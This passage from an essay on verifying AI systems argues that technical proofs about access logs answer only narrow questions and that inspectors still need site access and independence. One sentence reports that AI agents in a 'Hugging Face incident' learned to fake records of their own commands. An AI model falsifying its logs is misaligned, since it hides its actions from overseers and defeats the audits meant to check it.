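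These methods are very reliable for answering narrow questions. A proof about an access log is useful only if the log is accurate, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had learned to fake records of their own commands. A signed record from one server is no evidence about a second server that the developer did not disclose, or about an employee who takes a bribe. An inspector still has to visit the site, decide which machines matter and check that the records match what happens there. Technical proofs could make her job easier and stop others from altering her findings, but she would still need access and independence.
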